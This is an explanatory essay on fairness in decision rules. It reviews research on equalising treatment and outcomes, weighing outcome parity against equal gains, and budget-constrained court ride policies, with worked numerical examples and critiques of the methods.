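A new rule for everyone might aim to equalise both treatment and outcomes. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is possible for a decision with two options, such as treating someone or not, in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*. For people from two groups who have the same covariates, treatment and outcomes can both be equal only if neither group does better than the other under both options.

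Suppose 80% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 recover with treatment, and 50% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 recover without it. Group 1 leads by 10 points when treated, and group 2 leads by 10 points when untreated. The two leads cancel out if the clinic treats this share of each group:

share treated = untreated lead ÷ (untreated lead + treated lead) = 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 50%

The recovery rate is then 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65% in group 1 and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65% in group 2. If group 1's recovery rate were instead 10 points higher both with and without treatment, it would stay 10 points higher whenever both groups were treated at the same rate.

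The condition must hold for every combination of covariates, such as age and severity of illness, so it is stricter than the condition Jo and colleagues found for group averages in housing.

Even when a doubly equal rule exists, it may be a bad choice:

| Rule | Treated (groups 1, 2) | Recovered (groups 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment and equal outcomes | 50%, 50% | 65%, 65% |
| Highest equal outcomes | 67%, 100% | 70%, 70% |
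| Treat everyone | 100%, 100% | 80%, 70% |

If the clinic has enough treatment for everyone, the doubly equal rule leaves both groups worse off than treating everyone would. Yet the method that Bian and colleagues recommend would choose the doubly equal rule, because they look for the most valuable rule only among the fairest ones. When a rule achieves both kinds of equality exactly, it is the only candidate left.

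A decision-maker who may take group membership into account has more ways to equalise outcomes. In the earlier housing example, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 would stay housed without help. If a housing unit raises group 2 members' chance of staying housed by 40 percentage points on average, an agency could give units to half of group 2 and nobody in group 1, and 60% of each group would stay housed. Jo and colleagues prove that such a rule exists whenever the average benefit in the group that starts behind is at least as large as its initial disadvantage. Discrimination law may forbid such a rule, and members of group 1 who need housing would get none.

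Many agencies instead prioritize people with high vulnerability scores. Jo and colleagues show that this usually leaves outcomes unequal even if the scores are accurate, because the people most at risk without help aren't always those who would gain most from it.

### Searching for a compromise

When no rule achieves both kinds of equality, Bian and colleagues search for a compromise:

1. Score each possible rule on treatment unfairness. For each set of covariates, take the difference between the groups' chances of treatment and square it, then average the squares. Score outcome unfairness in the same way, using expected outcomes.
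2. Discard a rule if another is at least as fair on both scores and fairer on one.
3. From the rules that remain, choose the one with the highest value to the decision-maker, such as revenue.

Bian and colleagues find the remaining rules by minimising the larger of the two weighted scores, and they repeat the search with ten different weightings. Minimising a weighted sum of the scores would be simpler, but it can miss good compromises. Suppose three rules score 0 and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and 1 and 0.3. No choice of weights gives the middle rule the lowest sum. Minimising the larger score with equal weights selects the middle rule, because its larger score is 0.6, compared with 0.7 and 1 for the others.

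Because the scores are estimates, the search also accepts rules that score slightly worse than the best. Bian and colleagues set this slack at 2√(log *n* ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of people in the data.

They tried the method on two datasets, with sex as the protected characteristic in both. The first covers 18,276 Belgian motor insurance records, and the decision is whether to label a driver high-risk. Value is the insurer's average premium minus claims, and the customer's outcome is the negative of that amount. The second covers 335 North American undergraduates who applied to an entrepreneurship programme, and the decision is whether to admit them. Value and outcome both measure whether the applicant worked in a startup soon afterwards.

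| Data and rule | Value | Treatment unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, highest value | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Insurance, fair treatment only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Insurance, fair outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Insurance, double fairness | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Training, highest value | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Training, fair treatment only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
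| Training, fair outcomes only | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Training, double fairness | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In the insurance data, the double fairness rule is much fairer than the highest-value rule on both scores, and the insurer's average result is about 8% worse. But the dataset contains no premiums, so Bian and colleagues simulated them from the coverage plan, the number of claims and a surcharge of 20 for one sex. Their formula omits the risk label, so relabelling a driver would not change the simulated premium. The label's estimated effect on revenue therefore probably reflects other differences between the drivers.

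On the training data, the rule that aims only at fair treatment does better than the double fairness rule on both unfairness scores, so step 2 should have discarded the double fairness rule.

The search probably accepted the double fairness rule because of the slack, which is about 0.26 under the formula with 335 people. The fair-treatment rule's scores add up to only 0.02, so the search could accept rules with a total of up to about 0.28. The double fairness rule's total is 0.15. The search then chose the accepted rule with the highest value. With 18,276 drivers, the slack is only about 0.05.

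The choice may still be a good one. The double fairness rule would put about seven more people per 100 applicants to work in startups than the fair-treatment rule. But if the rule gives each applicant a definite yes or no, a score of 0.09 means that 9% of applicants would get a different answer if only their sex changed. Whether that is acceptable should not depend on a formula based on sample size. An auditor could set the limit on unfairness in advance and rerun the search with less slack to see whether it selects the same rule.

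The numbers are also uncertain, because only about 89 of the 335 applicants were women. The fair-treatment rule's perfect score is not enough to recommend it, since a programme that admitted nobody would score the same. Without a limit on places, the highest-value rule was to admit everyone, which also treats women and men equally. Bian and colleagues capped admissions at 179, the number the programme had admitted. An organisation with limited places should ask whether it could afford more before it looks for the fairest way to ration them.

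### Equal outcomes or equal gains

A remedy can aim to equalise how well the groups do, or how much each gains from the change. Suppose 70% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 succeed under the current policy, and there are three possible replacements:

| New policy | Group 1 succeeds | Group 2 succeeds | Gains (groups 1, 2) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 55% | +5, +5 | 20 points |
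| B | 70% | 65% | 0, +15 | 5 points |
| C | 60% | 60% | −10, +10 | 0 points |

Requiring equal gains allows only policy A, although policy B would do more for group 2 and harm neither group on average. Requiring equal outcomes allows only policy C, which also gives group 2 less than policy B would.

*Pragmatic Fairness* (Gultchin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) develops a version of each requirement. Its outcome constraint is milder than full equality. It splits a person's expected outcome into a part the decision can't change, a part the decision changes in the same way for both groups, and a part where the decision's effect depends on the group. The constraint limits the difference between groups only in the last part, so a gap with other causes can remain.

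They tested it on partly simulated data about funding for New York City schools, and on records of a programme that gave child care and home visits to premature infants. As they tightened the constraint, the model gave less funding to schools with mostly white pupils and fewer days of care to the children of white mothers. Those groups accounted for most of the lost benefit. Average results were still better than under the original policies, so this was levelling down only compared with what the model could have achieved without the constraint.

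The equal-gains constraint hardly changed either group's average results in the school data. But the constraint is harder to check, because nobody experiences both the old policy and the new one. Gultchin and colleagues estimated limits on the gains by assuming that the results follow bell curves.

They recommend the outcome constraint when the existing disparity is unjustified, and equal gains when it is legitimate or the decision-maker can do little about it. For example, a company updating a health app might want to avoid widening the gap between younger and older users. By that reasoning, equal gains is the wrong test for a lender that has just failed an audit, because it would preserve the gap the audit found. Equal gains could be useful later, when the lender changes its rules again.

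Gultchin and colleagues also acknowledge that outcome gaps may not matter in some decisions. If doctors can only give or withhold a treatment, saving as many lives as possible may be better than equalising the groups' recovery rates.

### Fixed rules and their consequences

In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) object to adopting any fairness rule without considering its consequences, because such a rule can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Their example is a public defender's office that pays for clients' rides to court. Clients who miss a hearing may go to jail. If one group lives farther away, its rides cost more, and an office that must spend the same amount on each group buys fewer rides in total, so more people miss court.

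They illustrated the problem with records of 65,193 court dates in Santa Clara County, California, where Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients. They assumed that rides cost $5 per mile each way and that everyone who gets a ride attends. Spending a budget of $50,000 a year on rides for the people who would benefit most per dollar would come to an average of $6.86 for each white client and $4.54 for each Vietnamese client.

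A simpler invented case shows who gains and who loses. An office has $48,000 to spend on rides for two groups of 5,000 clients each. A ride costs $20 for a client in the near group and $40 for one in the far group. In both groups, three-quarters of clients would appear without a ride and all would appear with one, so every four rides produce one extra appearance on average.

| Rule | Rides (near, far) | Extra appearances (near, far) | Total |
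|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | 2,400, 0 | 600, 0 | 600 |
| Equal spending | 1,200, 600 | 300, 150 | 450 |
| Equal rides | 800, 800 | 200, 200 | 400 |

Equal spending leads to 150 fewer appearances overall, with 150 more in the far group and 300 fewer in the near group. The case is therefore better evidence that equality can reduce the total benefit than that it hurts the group it protects. The clinic that treated half of each group is a clearer example of harm to the protected group, since both groups would have done better if it had treated everyone.

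Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose asking people which trade-offs they would accept, then calculating the policy that best fits their answers within the budget. The calculation adds up each policy's benefits and subtracts a penalty for differences between groups, using the answers to set the size of the penalty. In the invented case, an official who would give up at most 100 appearances to equalise spending would reject the equal-spending rule, but might accept a rule that partly equalises spending.

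The researchers asked 297 US adults to choose among five ways to divide the budget in a hypothetical town where Black clients lived farther from court. Most were willing to give up some court appearances to spend more on Black clients, and the average choice among both Democrats and Republicans was roughly equal spending. That average is close to the fixed rule the researchers criticise, although individual answers varied widely.

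Someone who believes that equal treatment is a right would reply that no survey can settle the question. If the office owes each client equal treatment, it can't trade that away just because other people would accept it, and a majority might vote to spend less on a minority. The respondents were members of the public rather than clients who risked jail. The Supreme Court took a similar view of individual rights in the Manhart pension case.

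This reply is strongest against a policy that gives someone less because of their race. It is less clear what it requires of the office, since equal spending, equal rides and no rides for anyone are all forms of equal treatment. To guarantee equal spending by race, the office would have to sort clients by race and adjust who gets a ride. It could rank clients by benefit per dollar without using race, although the model for Santa Clara did use race to predict who would miss court. People who agree that equal treatment is a right may therefore disagree about which of these rules violates it.
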